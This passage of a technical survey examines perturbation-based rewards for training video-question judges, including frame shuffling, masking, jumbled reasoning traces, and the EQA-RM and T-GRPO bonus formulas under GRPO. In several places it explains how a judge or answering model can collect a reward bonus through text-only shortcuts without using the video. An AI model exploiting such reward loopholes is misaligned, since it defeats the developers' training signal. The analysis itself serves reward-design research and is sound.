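| Which action occurs | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Answering a question about speed takes several frames, but their order hardly matters. Frame order also matters little for many other video questions. In *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled.

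Counting events is more sensitive to frame order than detecting whether an event happened. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the frames for 1,000 questions about very brief events. Qwen3.6-27B's counting accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0%, because repeated occurrences are hard to tell apart when the frames are out of order. Its accuracy on whether an event happened barely changed, from 28.9% to 29.6%.

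A judge may also be able to recover the original order of shuffled frames from other inputs. Some video models receive a written timestamp before each frame, and all the models Rahman tested assign each frame a position code. If the timestamps move with the frames, a judge can put the frames back in order. To test the position codes, Rahman played clips backwards but kept each frame's original code. Molmo2 described the events as if they ran forwards, while Qwen3-VL described them in reverse. A developer should therefore reorder the frames before the model assigns position codes and leave the timestamps in their original places.

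Reversing the whole clip is often better than shuffling it, because the new correct answer is known. A ball that rolled left now rolls right. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses reversed videos in this way to train question-answering models. But reversal turns picking up a cup into putting it down, so the question about the cup and the book would no longer fit the video. Models also tend to answer as if events ran forwards. For six of the seven models that Rahman tested on reversed clips, the forward answer made up 59% to 75% of the errors, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random.

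### Hiding regions or whole frames

A random mask removes scattered detail and leaves most of the picture. *EQA-RM* uses black squares of 16 by 16 pixels with a mask ratio of 0.15, on five frames per video. If each square is masked independently with that probability, an object that fills four squares is completely hidden in about one frame in 2,000 (0.15⁴). For one of the paper's questions, "Where can I charge my computer?", the answer is a white power strip on the carpet. The mask would usually hide at most part of the strip, and another frame might show the missing part, so the correct score would stay the same.

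Masking the evidence can lower accuracy much more than masking another part of the image. For each of 524 multiple-choice questions, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, masked the region the question was about and, separately, an equal area elsewhere. Qwen3.5-4B answered 37.0% correctly with the evidence hidden and 59.2% with the other region hidden. Hiding the other region lowered accuracy by 1.1 points compared with the original images, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 2.3. The gap between the two masks was 27.6 points when the evidence took up less than 0.21% of the image, and 13.7 points when it took up more than 2.4%. Small objects are therefore the best targets for an evidence mask, and a random mask is least likely to hit them.

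Some of the 37.0% must come from guessing among the options, so the fair score after masking is the text-only average, not zero. *VAUQ* (2026) also compared masks for measuring how much a model uses its image. Random masks worked less well than blanking the whole image, while masking an automatically estimated evidence region worked about as well as masking a known one.

Blanking every frame removes all the visual evidence, so it affects any question that needs the video. It doesn't affect questions that can be answered from the text alone. These may be common, since *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that benchmark accuracy was insensitive even to severe blacking-out and noise. A judge could also earn its bonus just by recognising a black screen.

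Replacing a video's frames with frames from another video removes the original evidence but adds new content. If the question is whether the dining chairs are tucked in, the new frames may show another dining room where they are, and "Yes" is still right. Someone therefore has to check each replacement to make sure it doesn't support the original answer.

Repeating one frame for the whole clip removes all motion and anything that appears only in other frames, but keeps the layout of the scene. This perturbation suits questions about movement and change. The developer has to choose the frame carefully, since the first frame can reveal which event came first.

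For brief events, the developer can remove just the frames that show them. Liu and colleagues did this for 300 questions, and accuracy fell for every question type in all three models they tested. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy dropped from 30.7% to 15.7% overall, and from 17.5% to 5.0% on questions about whether an event happened. Shuffling had not reduced its accuracy on those questions.

### Altering the reasoning trace

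Shuffling the steps of a trace changes their order but keeps every claim. The backpack trace has seven steps, including one that describes a black, backpack-shaped object on the floor and a final one that locates it next to a wooden chair. These two steps support the answer in any order.

The order of reasoning steps can matter little in text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of three models' own reasoning and had each model answer immediately. On competition mathematics, one model's accuracy stayed at 78.0%, while the others went from 91.3% to 90.9% and from 88.7% to 89.7%. On programming problems, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.6 points, although the paper's summary gives a drop of less than half a point for all subjects. These models were extracting answers, but a judge told to grade coherence should lower its score for shuffled reasoning.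 Coherence is one of three parts of the trace score in the *EQA-RM* rubric. If the parts count equally, a trace that gets no credit for coherence loses about 1.3 points out of 10.

Some shuffles barely change the order of the steps. *CRoS* (2026), a method for rewarding reasoning that influences the final answer, discards these by keeping only shuffles whose Kendall's rank correlation with the original order is below a set threshold. This correlation is the share of step pairs still in their original order minus the share now reversed. Another option is to remove steps. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), text-only reward models were noticeably worse at choosing answers when the first or last steps were missing, but removing the question hardly affected them.

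A more basic weakness of jumbled steps is that the disorder is visible in the text, so a judge can earn the bonus without looking at any frames.

A single false visual step, like those in the false traces of Khanbayov and Kurban, avoids this problem because the judge can detect the error only by checking the frames. It works for any question whose trace contains a checkable visual claim. Under the *EQA-RM* rubric, a false step that leaves the answer right should lower the score by up to 4 points, and one that also makes the answer wrong could lose the other 6 as well. The same reasoning applies to edits to the answer itself.

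### Which combinations justify a different score

The table applies these points to four questions, assuming that each answer is correct and well reasoned and scores 10 on the intact input. "Text-only" means the score should move to the average justified by the text, as in the example that gave 6.8.

| Perturbation | "Are the chairs tucked in?" | "Which did he pick up first?" | "How many times did she knock?" | "Did anything fall off the table?" |
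|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames shuffled | No change | Text-only, unless the frames still reveal the order | Text-only | Usually no change |
| Halves of the clip swapped, one event in each | No change | High to low | No change | No change |
| Random 15% mask | Almost always no change | Almost always no change | Almost always no change | Almost always no change |
| Evidence hidden in every frame | Text-only | Text-only | Text-only | Text-only |
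| First frame held | No change if it shows all the chairs | Text-only, unless it shows the first event | Text-only | Text-only |
| All frames blanked | Text-only | Text-only | Text-only | Text-only |
| Frames from another video | Depends on the new frames | Depends on the new frames | Depends on the new frames | Depends on the new frames |
| Steps jumbled | Down by about 1 at most | Down by about 1 at most | Down by about 1 at most | Down by about 1 at most |
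| One false visual step, answer still right | Down by up to 4 | Down by up to 4 | Down by up to 4 | Down by up to 4 |

For the chairs, all three perturbations in *EQA-RM* fall in rows where the correct score changes little or not at all.

### Shuffled frames in a study of reinforcement learning

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, tested whether rewarding correct answers teaches a model to use the order of frames. They used GRPO to train models that answer questions, not judges, and added a small reward for format. Their main test has 105 questions about what would have happened under different conditions in computer-generated videos of colliding objects. Each model saw the frames in order, then shuffled, then not at all. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on similar questions. Random choice would give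 25%.

| Model | In order | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9 | 40.0 → 42.9 | 17.1 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2 | 20.0 → 22.9 | 4.8 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8 | 67.6 → 66.7 | 16.2 → 31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5 | 10.5 → 30.5 | 18.1 → 23.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.8 points with ordered frames (95% interval −5.6 to 15.1) and 10.5 points with no frames (95% interval 0.9 to 20.6), so the improvement was clearer when the model saw no video. Better guessing or answer formatting could explain that improvement. Formatting probably played a part, because some of the starting scores are far below chance.

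Only Qwen3-VL-4B learned to benefit from frame order on this test. After training, it scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones (interval 2.7 to 22.0). Across all the models, training data and test sets, including two sets of real videos, 38 of the 41 intervals for this advantage included zero. The median interval was 10.2 points wide, so order could still have provided a modest benefit that these tests didn't detect. The results also don't show whether the questions could be answered without the order or the models couldn't use it.

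In a separate experiment with new test questions, Sadhu and Cooper compared GRPO with ordinary supervised training, in three runs each. GRPO produced lower accuracy on ordered frames (67.4% against 71.3%) and no clear improvement in the use of order. In the first experiment, training only on synthetic videos also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on one set of real videos from 70.7% to 44.0%.

They warn that the original answer may still be recoverable after shuffling, since the frames still show the objects, their states and other physical cues. They did not check each question for this. They propose rewarding the use of order only where order decides the answer, with examples whose correct answer changes when events are reversed or rearranged and where both versions look plausible. They have not tested such a reward.

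### Four versions of the same physical event

In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) compared several perturbations by testing ten models on 1,560 clips of events such as pouring, sliding and colliding. Each model saw each clip in its original form, with shuffled frames, in blurred greyscale, and with half the frames replaced by black ones. It had to state what happened, when (as a time span) and where (as a box in the image).

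Their comparison uses a combined score instead of plain accuracy. With $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ as the scores from 0 to 1 for what, when and where, it is

$$-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log(1 - c_i + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The table follows from the published figures for the main set of questions.

| Condition | Models scoring higher than on the original | Median score, as % of original | Range, as % of original |
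|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 8 of 10 | 108 | 96–140 |
| Greyscale and blurred | 8 of 10 | 107 | 93–130 |
| Half the frames black | 5 of 10 | 99 | 71–134 |

Most models scored higher on shuffled or blurred clips, which cannot mean that they understood these clips better. Part of the explanation is that the combined score becomes very large whenever one component is exactly right, so a few more lucky matches can raise an average. The answer key also kept the original time span when the frames were shuffled. If a collision happened at second four and shuffling scattered its frames across the clip, "second four" was no longer a correct answer to "when?" but still earned full marks. The answer to "what?" usually remained correct, so the same perturbation made the answer key wrong for one part of the task and not for another.

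Osmanli and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from clips that a model had already done badly on. When a model had located the event well, shuffling and black frames usually lowered its score. The researchers treat a gain as a sign that the score is sensitive to the change, not that the model is reasoning better about physics.

### Making the signal valid, and the cost

A developer who plans to shuffle frames should first choose questions that depend on frame order. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) does this by giving each question to GPT-4o with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. The model gets five attempts in each condition, with the answer options rearranged, and passes only if all five are right. A question counts as temporal if the model passes only with ordered frames. A model guessing among four options would get all five right about once in 1,000 times.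 The test takes 20 model calls per question, or about 14,000 for a training set the size of the one in *EQA-RM* (697 examples). Finding new videos may take more work, since a dataset of still rooms will yield few such questions.

*TOC-Bench* (2026) uses a similar filter but keeps questions that its model gets wrong with both ordered and shuffled frames. Keeping them is reasonable for a hard benchmark, but they should be dropped when the score difference is used as a training reward, because there is no evidence that their answers depend on frame order.

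To mask the evidence, the developer needs to know where it is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an automatic method that takes the main noun from the question, has an object detector draw a box around that object, and has a segmentation model trace its outline. This takes two model runs per image, and on video it must be repeated for each frame where the object appears. The method will fail on "Where can I charge my computer?", where the noun is "computer" but the evidence is a power strip. In such cases the developer has to take the object from the correct answer or pay someone to draw the box.

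The evidence mask also needs to be compared with a mask over a random region of equal area, because the judge may be reacting to black patches in general rather than to the loss of evidence. If masking the random region changes the score as much as masking the evidence does, the judge should get no bonus. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) makes this comparison on medical images, and *Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a similar one into training. The comparison adds at least one more judge run per example.

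The last check is whether the perturbed input still supports the answer. A strong model can check this with little effort by answering the question several times from the perturbed input. If it is right more often than it is with no frames, some evidence remains and the example should be discarded. But a wrong answer does not prove that the evidence is gone. When Liu and colleagues had people review the sampled frames for 300 questions, the reviewers found enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of them, depending on which model's frames they reviewed. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

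People therefore still need to check at least a sample of the examples. If a check takes two minutes, two reviewers who each check 700 examples would need about 47 hours in total. A simulator can reduce this work by producing failures whose correct score is known. Reviewers should also note how visible each change is, because the judge can't learn from a valid edit that is too faint for it to notice.

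## Writing the reward that compares intact and perturbed inputs

After choosing the perturbations, the developer needs a formula that turns the judge's scores on intact and perturbed inputs into a reward. Whether the comparison affects training depends on small details of that formula. Chen and colleagues published such a formula in June 2025 for EQA-RM, their judge of answers about household videos, and named the method Contrastive GRPO. As printed, the formula also gives its bonus to judges that ignore the perturbation, and the bonus has no effect on the GRPO update.

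### The reward in EQA-RM

Each training example has a true score $y$ from 0 to 10, which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned given the correct answer and people then checked. The judge being trained writes a critique and a score $s$ for the intact input. It also scores three perturbed versions: shuffled frames, masked frames, and the intact frames with a jumbled reasoning trace.

The accuracy reward for an output is

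$$R_{\text{acc}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{s - y}{10}\right)^2\right).$$

A score earns 0.99 if it is off by one point, 0.96 if it is off by two, and 0.75 if it is off by five. A format reward $R_{\text{format}}$ adds 1 if the critique and score follow the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The contrastive bonus compares averages. Let $\bar{R}$ be the mean accuracy reward on intact inputs in a batch, and $\bar{R}_k$ the mean on inputs with perturbation $k$. Then

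$$B_k = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } \bar{R} \geq 0.95\,\bar{R}_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The total reward for an output on the intact input is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \frac{B_{\text{shuffled}} + B_{\text{masked}} + B_{\text{jumbled}}}{3}.$$

The maximum reward is 2.3, and each perturbation contributes at most 0.1. The formulas measure accuracy on a perturbed input against the true score of the intact one. Only outputs on the intact input receive rewards, so outputs on perturbed inputs affect training only through the averages. Chen and colleagues used a batch size of 1 and sampled eight outputs per example, so each average presumably covers eight outputs for a single input.

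### The earlier rule for answering models

*Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar bonus three months earlier for a model that answers questions about videos. Its method, T-GRPO, has the model answer each question several times with the frames in order and several times with them shuffled. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers with ordered frames and $\tilde{p}$ the share with shuffled frames. If $p \geq \tilde{p}$, every correct answer in the ordered group earns an extra 0.3. Wrong answers never earn the bonus, because Feng and colleagues expected that giving it to all answers would weaken the training signal.

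In both papers, the formula is looser than the description. Feng and colleagues write in their introduction that the ordered group must do better than the shuffled one, but their formula also gives the bonus for a tie. Chen and colleagues write that their judge earns a reward only when it is more accurate on the intact input, but their formula allows it to be up to 5% less accurate. *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) still gives correct answers a bonus when accuracy with ordered frames is at least as high as accuracy with shuffled ones.

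### Earning the bonus without reacting to the perturbation

If an answer has a true score of 8 and the judge gives it 8, 7, 9 and 6 in four outputs on the intact video, the accuracy rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.985. If the judge gives the same four scores when the frames are shuffled, the mean is still 0.985 and the threshold is 0.95 × 0.985 ≈ 0.936, so the judge earns the bonus even though its scores did not change. It would earn the bonus even if it scored the shuffled version 8 every time, and so was more accurate on shuffled frames than on ordered ones.

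The condition is easier to interpret in terms of errors. Let $E$ be the mean squared error on intact inputs and $E_k$ the mean squared error on perturbed ones. Mean accuracy is $1 - E/100$, so the condition becomes

$$1 - \frac{E}{100} \geq 0.95\left(1 - \frac{E_k}{100}\right) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E \leq 5 + 0.95\,E_k.$$

The judge earns the bonus whenever $E$ is 5 or less (a root-mean-square error of at most about 2.24 points), no matter how it scores the perturbed inputs. When $E$ is larger, the judge loses the bonus only if it does clearly better on the perturbed inputs than on the intact ones, as the table shows.

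| Error on intact inputs (points) | Judge loses the bonus only if its error on perturbed inputs is below |
|---|---|
| 2.24 or less | Never loses it |
| 3 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 4.59 |

A judge that ignores a perturbation has the same error on intact and perturbed inputs, apart from chance. Setting $E_k = E$ turns the rule's condition into $E \leq 100$, which is always true on a scale from 0 to 10. The rule can therefore exclude a judge that does much better on perturbed inputs, but it cannot distinguish a judge that uses the frames from one that doesn't.

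T-GRPO has no 5% allowance, but chance has a similar effect. If a model ignores frame order and gets a question right half the time, then with eight answers in each group, the ordered group will do at least as well as the shuffled group about 60% of the time. Excluding ties would reduce this to 40%. Requiring at least three more correct answers in the ordered group would reduce it to about 11%, and requiring at least four more, to about 4%. Near-ties are probably usual in practice, since Sadhu and Cooper rarely found a clear difference between their trained models' results on ordered and shuffled frames.

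### Why a shared bonus cancels

GRPO compares each output with the others in its group, so a reward that all of them receive has no effect. If every output earns an extra $b$, the advantage is

$$\frac{(r_i + b) - (\text{mean}(r) + b)}{\text{std}(r + b)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

because adding a constant shifts the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. In the example with scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6, the advantages are +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67, with or without the bonus.

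The EQA-RM bonus depends only on batch averages, so every output in a group receives the same amount. Pooling several inputs into one batch would not change this. As described, Contrastive GRPO makes the same updates as GRPO with only the accuracy and format rewards, so generating outputs on perturbed inputs wastes computation.

According to the list of training settings, an output receives the bonus only if its accuracy reward is at least 0.1, a condition the formula omits. This condition doesn't make the bonus differ between outputs whose scores stay within the 1 to 10 range that the scoring prompts ask for, because the largest possible error in that range is 9 points and an accuracy reward below 0.1 requires an error of about 9.5 or more. An output with no readable score might count as having zero accuracy and lose the bonus, but that would only reinforce the required layout.

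The version Chen and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 has the same bonus rule and minimum. They also report large differences in accuracy between judges trained with different bonuses, which a bonus that cancels out cannot cause. Either the training code assigns the bonus differently from the formula, or the differences come from chance variation between training runs. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the code repository, UNITES-Lab/EQA-RM, to see which outputs receive the bonus.

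#### How much of the T-GRPO bonus survives

Because T-GRPO gives the bonus only to correct answers, it avoids this simple cancellation. Dividing by the standard deviation can still remove the effect. Consider a multiple-choice question where every output follows the required format. The reward then has only two values, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the advantage of a correct answer is

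$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{p}},$$

whatever the gap between the two values. With half the answers correct, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether a correct answer earns 1 or 1.3.

The temporal bonus matters only if something else also varies between the outputs. Video-R1 also rewards length, adding 0.2 for correct answers whose response is between 320 and 512 tokens long. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, one correct answer within the length range and one correct answer outside it. The temporal bonus changes the correct answers' advantages from 1.17 and 0.81 to 1.14 and 0.85. This slightly reduces the effect of length, but it does not favour the answer that made better use of the frame order.

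Kumar and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. Without it, the T-GRPO bonus would increase the advantages in the half-correct group from ±0.5 to ±0.65, so training would give more weight to questions on which the model did at least as well with ordered frames as with shuffled ones.

*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) describes a comparison that takes less compute. The model answers the question once with shuffled frames, always choosing the most probable next token, and the reward for that answer is subtracted from the reward for every output on the ordered frames. Under GRPO, the subtracted amount is the same for the whole group, so it also cancels when the group mean is subtracted. It would have an effect in a reinforcement-learning method that does not subtract a group mean, because a correct answer would earn 1 if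 the answer on shuffled frames was wrong and 0 if it was also correct.

### "Less accurate" does not mean "lower"

The goal is for the judge to give less accurate scores to perturbed inputs, not necessarily lower ones. For a good answer, a less accurate score is usually lower, since a score of 9 has little room to rise. But it can be higher if the answer is bad. Suppose an answer has a true score of 2 but reads as well as a correct one. With the frames blanked, its text-only score is about 7. The table shows how three judges might respond.

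| Score, intact → blanked | Accuracy reward, intact → blanked | Lower score? | Less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 7 | 1.00 → 0.75 | No | Yes |
| 6 → 3 | 0.84 → 0.99 | Yes | No |
| 2 → 0 | 1.00 → 0.96 | Yes | Yes |

A bonus for scoring perturbed inputs lower would exclude the judge that moves from 2 to 7, even though that judge behaves correctly. It would also reward the judge that moves from 6 to 3, which is far too lenient when it can see the frames. A bonus based on accuracy gets both cases right. Even under the loose EQA-RM rule, the lenient judge would not receive the bonus, because 0.84 is below 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

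A weakness of the accuracy rule is that it passes the judge that moves from 2 to 0, even though the score moved in the wrong direction. The rule compares the new score with the old true score of 2, so any departure from 2 counts as a success, whether or not it is justified.

This problem gets worse if the developer tightens the rule without checking the perturbations. A good judge will be equally accurate on ordered and shuffled frames of the dining-room video, so a strict rule would deny it the bonus even though its judgments are correct. The published rule avoids this only because it penalises almost no judges.

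If the developer knows the correct score for the perturbed input, it is simpler to make that input a separate training example with its own score. In the video of the cup and the book, swapping the halves of the clip changes the correct score for "the cup" from 10 to 2, but not the text. A judge that relies only on the text has to give both versions the same score. Its best choice is 6, which is four points off on each version and earns an accuracy reward of 0.84. A judge that follows the order of events can earn 1.00 on both. Each version has its own GRPO group, so the accuracy reward does not cancel, and no contrastive bonus is needed.

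### Repairing the group comparison

Perturbations without a known correct score still need a comparison. One fix is to require a margin, for example that mean accuracy be at least 0.05 higher on the intact input. In the example with a true score of 8, the judge that gave 8, 7, 9 and 6 in both conditions would no longer earn the bonus. If hiding the evidence changed its scores to 5, 4, 6 and 5, its mean accuracy would fall from 0.985 to 0.905, and it would earn the bonus.

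The margin corrects the condition but not the cancellation, because all four outputs still receive the same bonus. It also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs, which can be considerable with only eight outputs per condition. A margin on the accuracy scale is also hard to meet for a judge with small errors. If its scores on the intact input are perfect, a margin of 0.05 requires an error of at least 2.24 points on the perturbed input.

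Giving the bonus only to accurate outputs, as T-GRPO does, has more effect in a judge than in a model answering multiple-choice questions, because the judge's accuracy reward takes many values. Suppose outputs within one point of the true score earn an extra 0.1. The advantages for the scores 8, 7, 9 and 6 change as follows:

- Without the bonus: +1.00, +0.33, +0.33, −1.67.
- With the bonus: +0.69, +0.52, +0.52, −1.73.

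The main change is that a near miss now earns almost as much reward as the exact score. Every accurate output gets the bonus, even if the judge based its score on the text alone.

A developer might instead want examples that pass the comparison to count for more in training. Changing the reward cannot do this in standard GRPO, because the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of outputs, however large the rewards are, unless the rewards are all equal. The developer would have to compute the advantages first and then multiply them by a weight, such as 1.3 for groups that pass the margin. Training would then concentrate on inputs where the judge already uses the frames, but it would still not distinguish outputs that used them from outputs that didn't.

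### Measuring sensitivity for each output

To favour outputs that depend on the frames, the developer needs to measure that dependence separately for each output. Comparing a single output from each condition does not do this, because chance variation can outweigh the effect of the perturbation, as it did in the replays by AlHamidi and colleagues. A more precise method avoids this variation by keeping the text of one output fixed and computing how probable that text is with the perturbed frames.

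#### The drop in log-probability

In *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026) use this method to train models to find when an event in a video starts and ends. They were responding to an earlier model, Time-R1, which performed about equally well whether it learned to reason first or to answer directly. Only 8.3% of its reasoning contained explicit timestamps. They also criticise T-GRPO for giving all responses the same bonus regardless of how well they reason.

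Shuffling a whole video would make the true start and end times meaningless, so Zheng and colleagues shuffle only the frames near those two moments. Let $c_i$ be the reasoning in output $i$, with $n_i$ tokens, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the intact and perturbed inputs. The sensitivity of the output is

$$d_i = \frac{\log \pi(c_i \mid x) - \log \pi(c_i \mid x')}{n_i},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. An output earns a bonus if its $d_i$ is above the group average and its predicted time span overlaps the true one by more than a set threshold. The second condition prevents a bonus for confident reasoning about the wrong event.

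For a judge, $c_i$ would be the critique. Suppose it states that the chair on the far side stands "away" from the table. The judge might give "away" a probability of 0.8 with the intact frames and 0.2 with the chair masked. The drop for that word is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Words such as "the" would hardly change. If a critique of 40 tokens contains two words like "away", the average drop per token is about 0.07.

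#### The KL divergence

Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of just the one in the text. If "away" and "in" were the only options in the chair example, the divergence would be

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83.$$

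The researchers built the method for models that answer questions, after finding that ordinary GRPO can strengthen shortcuts. They tested a model repeatedly during training on original videos and on versions with the key segments replaced by generated clips. In the altered versions, the original answer was wrong and "None of the above" was right. The model chose the original answer at different rates on the original and altered videos, but that difference shrank as training went on. They also measured how much the video reduced the model's uncertainty about each word of the correct response. That reduction shrank during training, even though the model became more certain overall.

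Their method computes the divergence for each token after weakening the video, for instance by replacing frames or masking regions. It then multiplies the token's advantage by a weight between $1 - \lambda$ and $1 + \lambda$. Because $\lambda$ is less than 1, the weight can change the size of an update but not its direction. Tokens that depend more on the video tend to be reinforced more when the output's advantage is positive and penalized less when it is negative.

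Liang and colleagues standardise the divergences within each response, so they average zero whether the response relied heavily on the video or barely at all. The weights therefore mainly move credit between the words of one response and do little to favour a response that used the video over one that didn't. The comparison across the group in Zheng and colleagues' method is more suitable for a contrastive bonus.

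Liang and colleagues' full method scored 78.7% on TempCompass with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. The KL weights may account for only part of this gain, because the method also includes a second signal based on lessons the model draws from its right and wrong responses.

Another way to avoid cancellation is to keep sensitivity out of the group-relative reward. *VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) does this by training sensitivity through a separate loss.

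### Recomputing the example

The table applies a version of Zheng and colleagues' rule to the answer with a true score of 8. The log-probability drops are invented and average 0.04. An output earns an extra 0.1 if its drop is above that average and its score is within one point of the true score.

| Output | Score | Accuracy reward | Log-probability drop | Advantage under the EQA-RM formula | Advantage with the per-output bonus |
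|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.07 | +1.00 | +1.07 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.33 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.06 | +0.33 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.02 | −1.67 | −1.23 |

Outputs 2 and 3 are equally accurate, and the EQA-RM formula gives them the same reward. With the per-output bonus, training reinforces output 3, whose critique depended on the frames, and discourages output 2, whose critique would have been almost as probable without the evidence.

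The size of the bonus matters because the accuracy reward is so flat near the true score. A bonus of 0.1 offsets an error of 3.2 points, and a bonus of 0.3 offsets an error of 5.5 points. With a bonus of 0.3 in this example, the advantages would be +1.03, −0.90, +0.97 and −1.09, so accuracy would hardly matter beyond the one-point limit. A bonus of 0.02 would give +1.09, −0.22, +0.65 and −1.53, which still separates outputs 2 and 3 but gives the least accurate output by far the lowest advantage. A developer should therefore start with a much smaller bonus than the 0.3 in the published formulas, or use an accuracy reward that falls more steeply.

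Comparing each output's drop in log-probability with the group average can also reward an output when the whole group ignores the frames. Unless all the drops are equal, at least one is above average, however trivial the differences. The developer can prevent such rewards by giving the bonus only if hiding the evidence lowers an output's log-probability clearly more than a harmless change does.

The measure also applies to the critique, not directly to the score. Computing the drop for the score alone would miss much of the effect. Once the critique states that a chair is away from the table, a low score remains probable even with the chair masked, because the critique is still in the judge's context. But a critique can describe the frames in detail and then end in a score based on the fluency of the trace. That critique will also show a large drop if the perturbation blanks every frame.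 Masking only the relevant evidence limits this problem, since descriptions of the curtains or the carpet should then stay about as probable as before.

### The extra computation

The compute required depends mainly on whether the judge has to write new outputs for the perturbed inputs. The table assumes eight outputs for each intact input and, for EQA-RM, eight more for each of its three perturbations. A scoring pass is one run of the judge over text it has already written, to obtain the probabilities.

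| Method | Extra outputs to write per example | Extra scoring passes per example |
|---|---|---|
| EQA-RM, three perturbations | 24 | 0 |
| T-GRPO, shuffled frames | 8 | 0 |
| One answer on shuffled frames | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability drop, one perturbation | 0 | 8 |
| Log-probability drop, one perturbation and one harmless change | 0 | 16 |

The count for T-GRPO comes from *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reproduced the method with eight ordered and eight shuffled outputs per question. The paper also describes ArrowRL, which needs only one extra output, on the reversed video.

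With the 697 training examples in EQA-RM, three perturbations would require the judge to write 16,728 extra outputs per epoch. The log-probability drop with one perturbation and one harmless change would instead need 11,152 scoring passes. A scoring pass is much faster than writing an output, because the judge writes one token at a time, up to 768 tokens in EQA-RM, but can process a finished text all at once. The probabilities on the intact input take almost no extra compute, since GRPO already computes them for its update. The KL divergence needs the same number of scoring passes but more memory, because it uses the probability of every possible token at each position.

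## Results of a judge trained on shuffled frames, masked frames and jumbled reasoning

Chen and colleagues trained their judge, EQA-RM, with Contrastive GRPO. Training raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 42.5%, and combining 32 critiques of each answer raised it to 61.9%. These gains don't show whether the judge learned to use the video, because every test input was intact.

### The answers and their reference scores

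The videos and questions come from *OpenEQA* (2024), a benchmark of open-ended questions about real indoor spaces. Chen and colleagues used its videos from two collections of scanned rooms, ScanNet and HM3D. They had Gemini-2.0-Flash write several answers to each question, each with a reasoning trace. To get wrong answers as well as right ones, they told the model to confidently give a plausible incorrect answer whenever the evidence was insufficient. Many wrong answers should therefore read about as well as the right ones, though nobody has checked this by running a judge without the frames.

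Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was given the correct answer, then assigned each answer a reference score. Under the rubric, 60% of the score depended on how closely the answer matched the correct one in meaning. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of these scores people checked or changed.

EQA-RM has to estimate the same score from only five frames, without being given the correct answer. The answering model had the whole video, so EQA-RM may be unable to check some of its answers.

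In one published case, the question was "Are the chairs tucked into the table?" and the correct answer was yes. The model answered no, and its trace described the chairs as pulled out. The reference score was 4, the highest the rubric allows for a completely wrong answer. GPT-4o gave the response a 9 and called its visual grounding accurate. EQA-RM gave it a 5 and objected that the chairs were partly tucked in.

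The training set has 697 answers, all about ScanNet videos. The test set has 713 answers about other ScanNet videos and 823 about HM3D videos. These add up to 1,536, although the paper gives the total as 1,546. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall accuracy, which is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on ScanNet and HM3D.

### The two training stages

EQA-RM started as Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters. In the first stage of training, a second model wrote several critiques and scores for each training answer without seeing the correct answer. Chen and colleagues kept a critique only if its score was close to the reference score. If all the scores for an answer were close, they discarded all its critiques because the answer was too easy to score. EQA-RM then learned to imitate the remaining critiques in two passes through the data.

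This filter also removes the hardest answers, since an answer with no close critique contributes nothing to the training data. The first stage therefore covers only answers that the second model scored accurately on some attempts and inaccurately on others. Chen and colleagues don't report how many critiques remained.

The second stage, Contrastive GRPO, made one pass through the 697 answers with a batch size of 1, so the judge received at most 697 updates.

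### Accuracy and error

The table reports accuracy, which is the percentage of scores within two points of the reference, and root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. RMSE is in points and gives large errors more weight.

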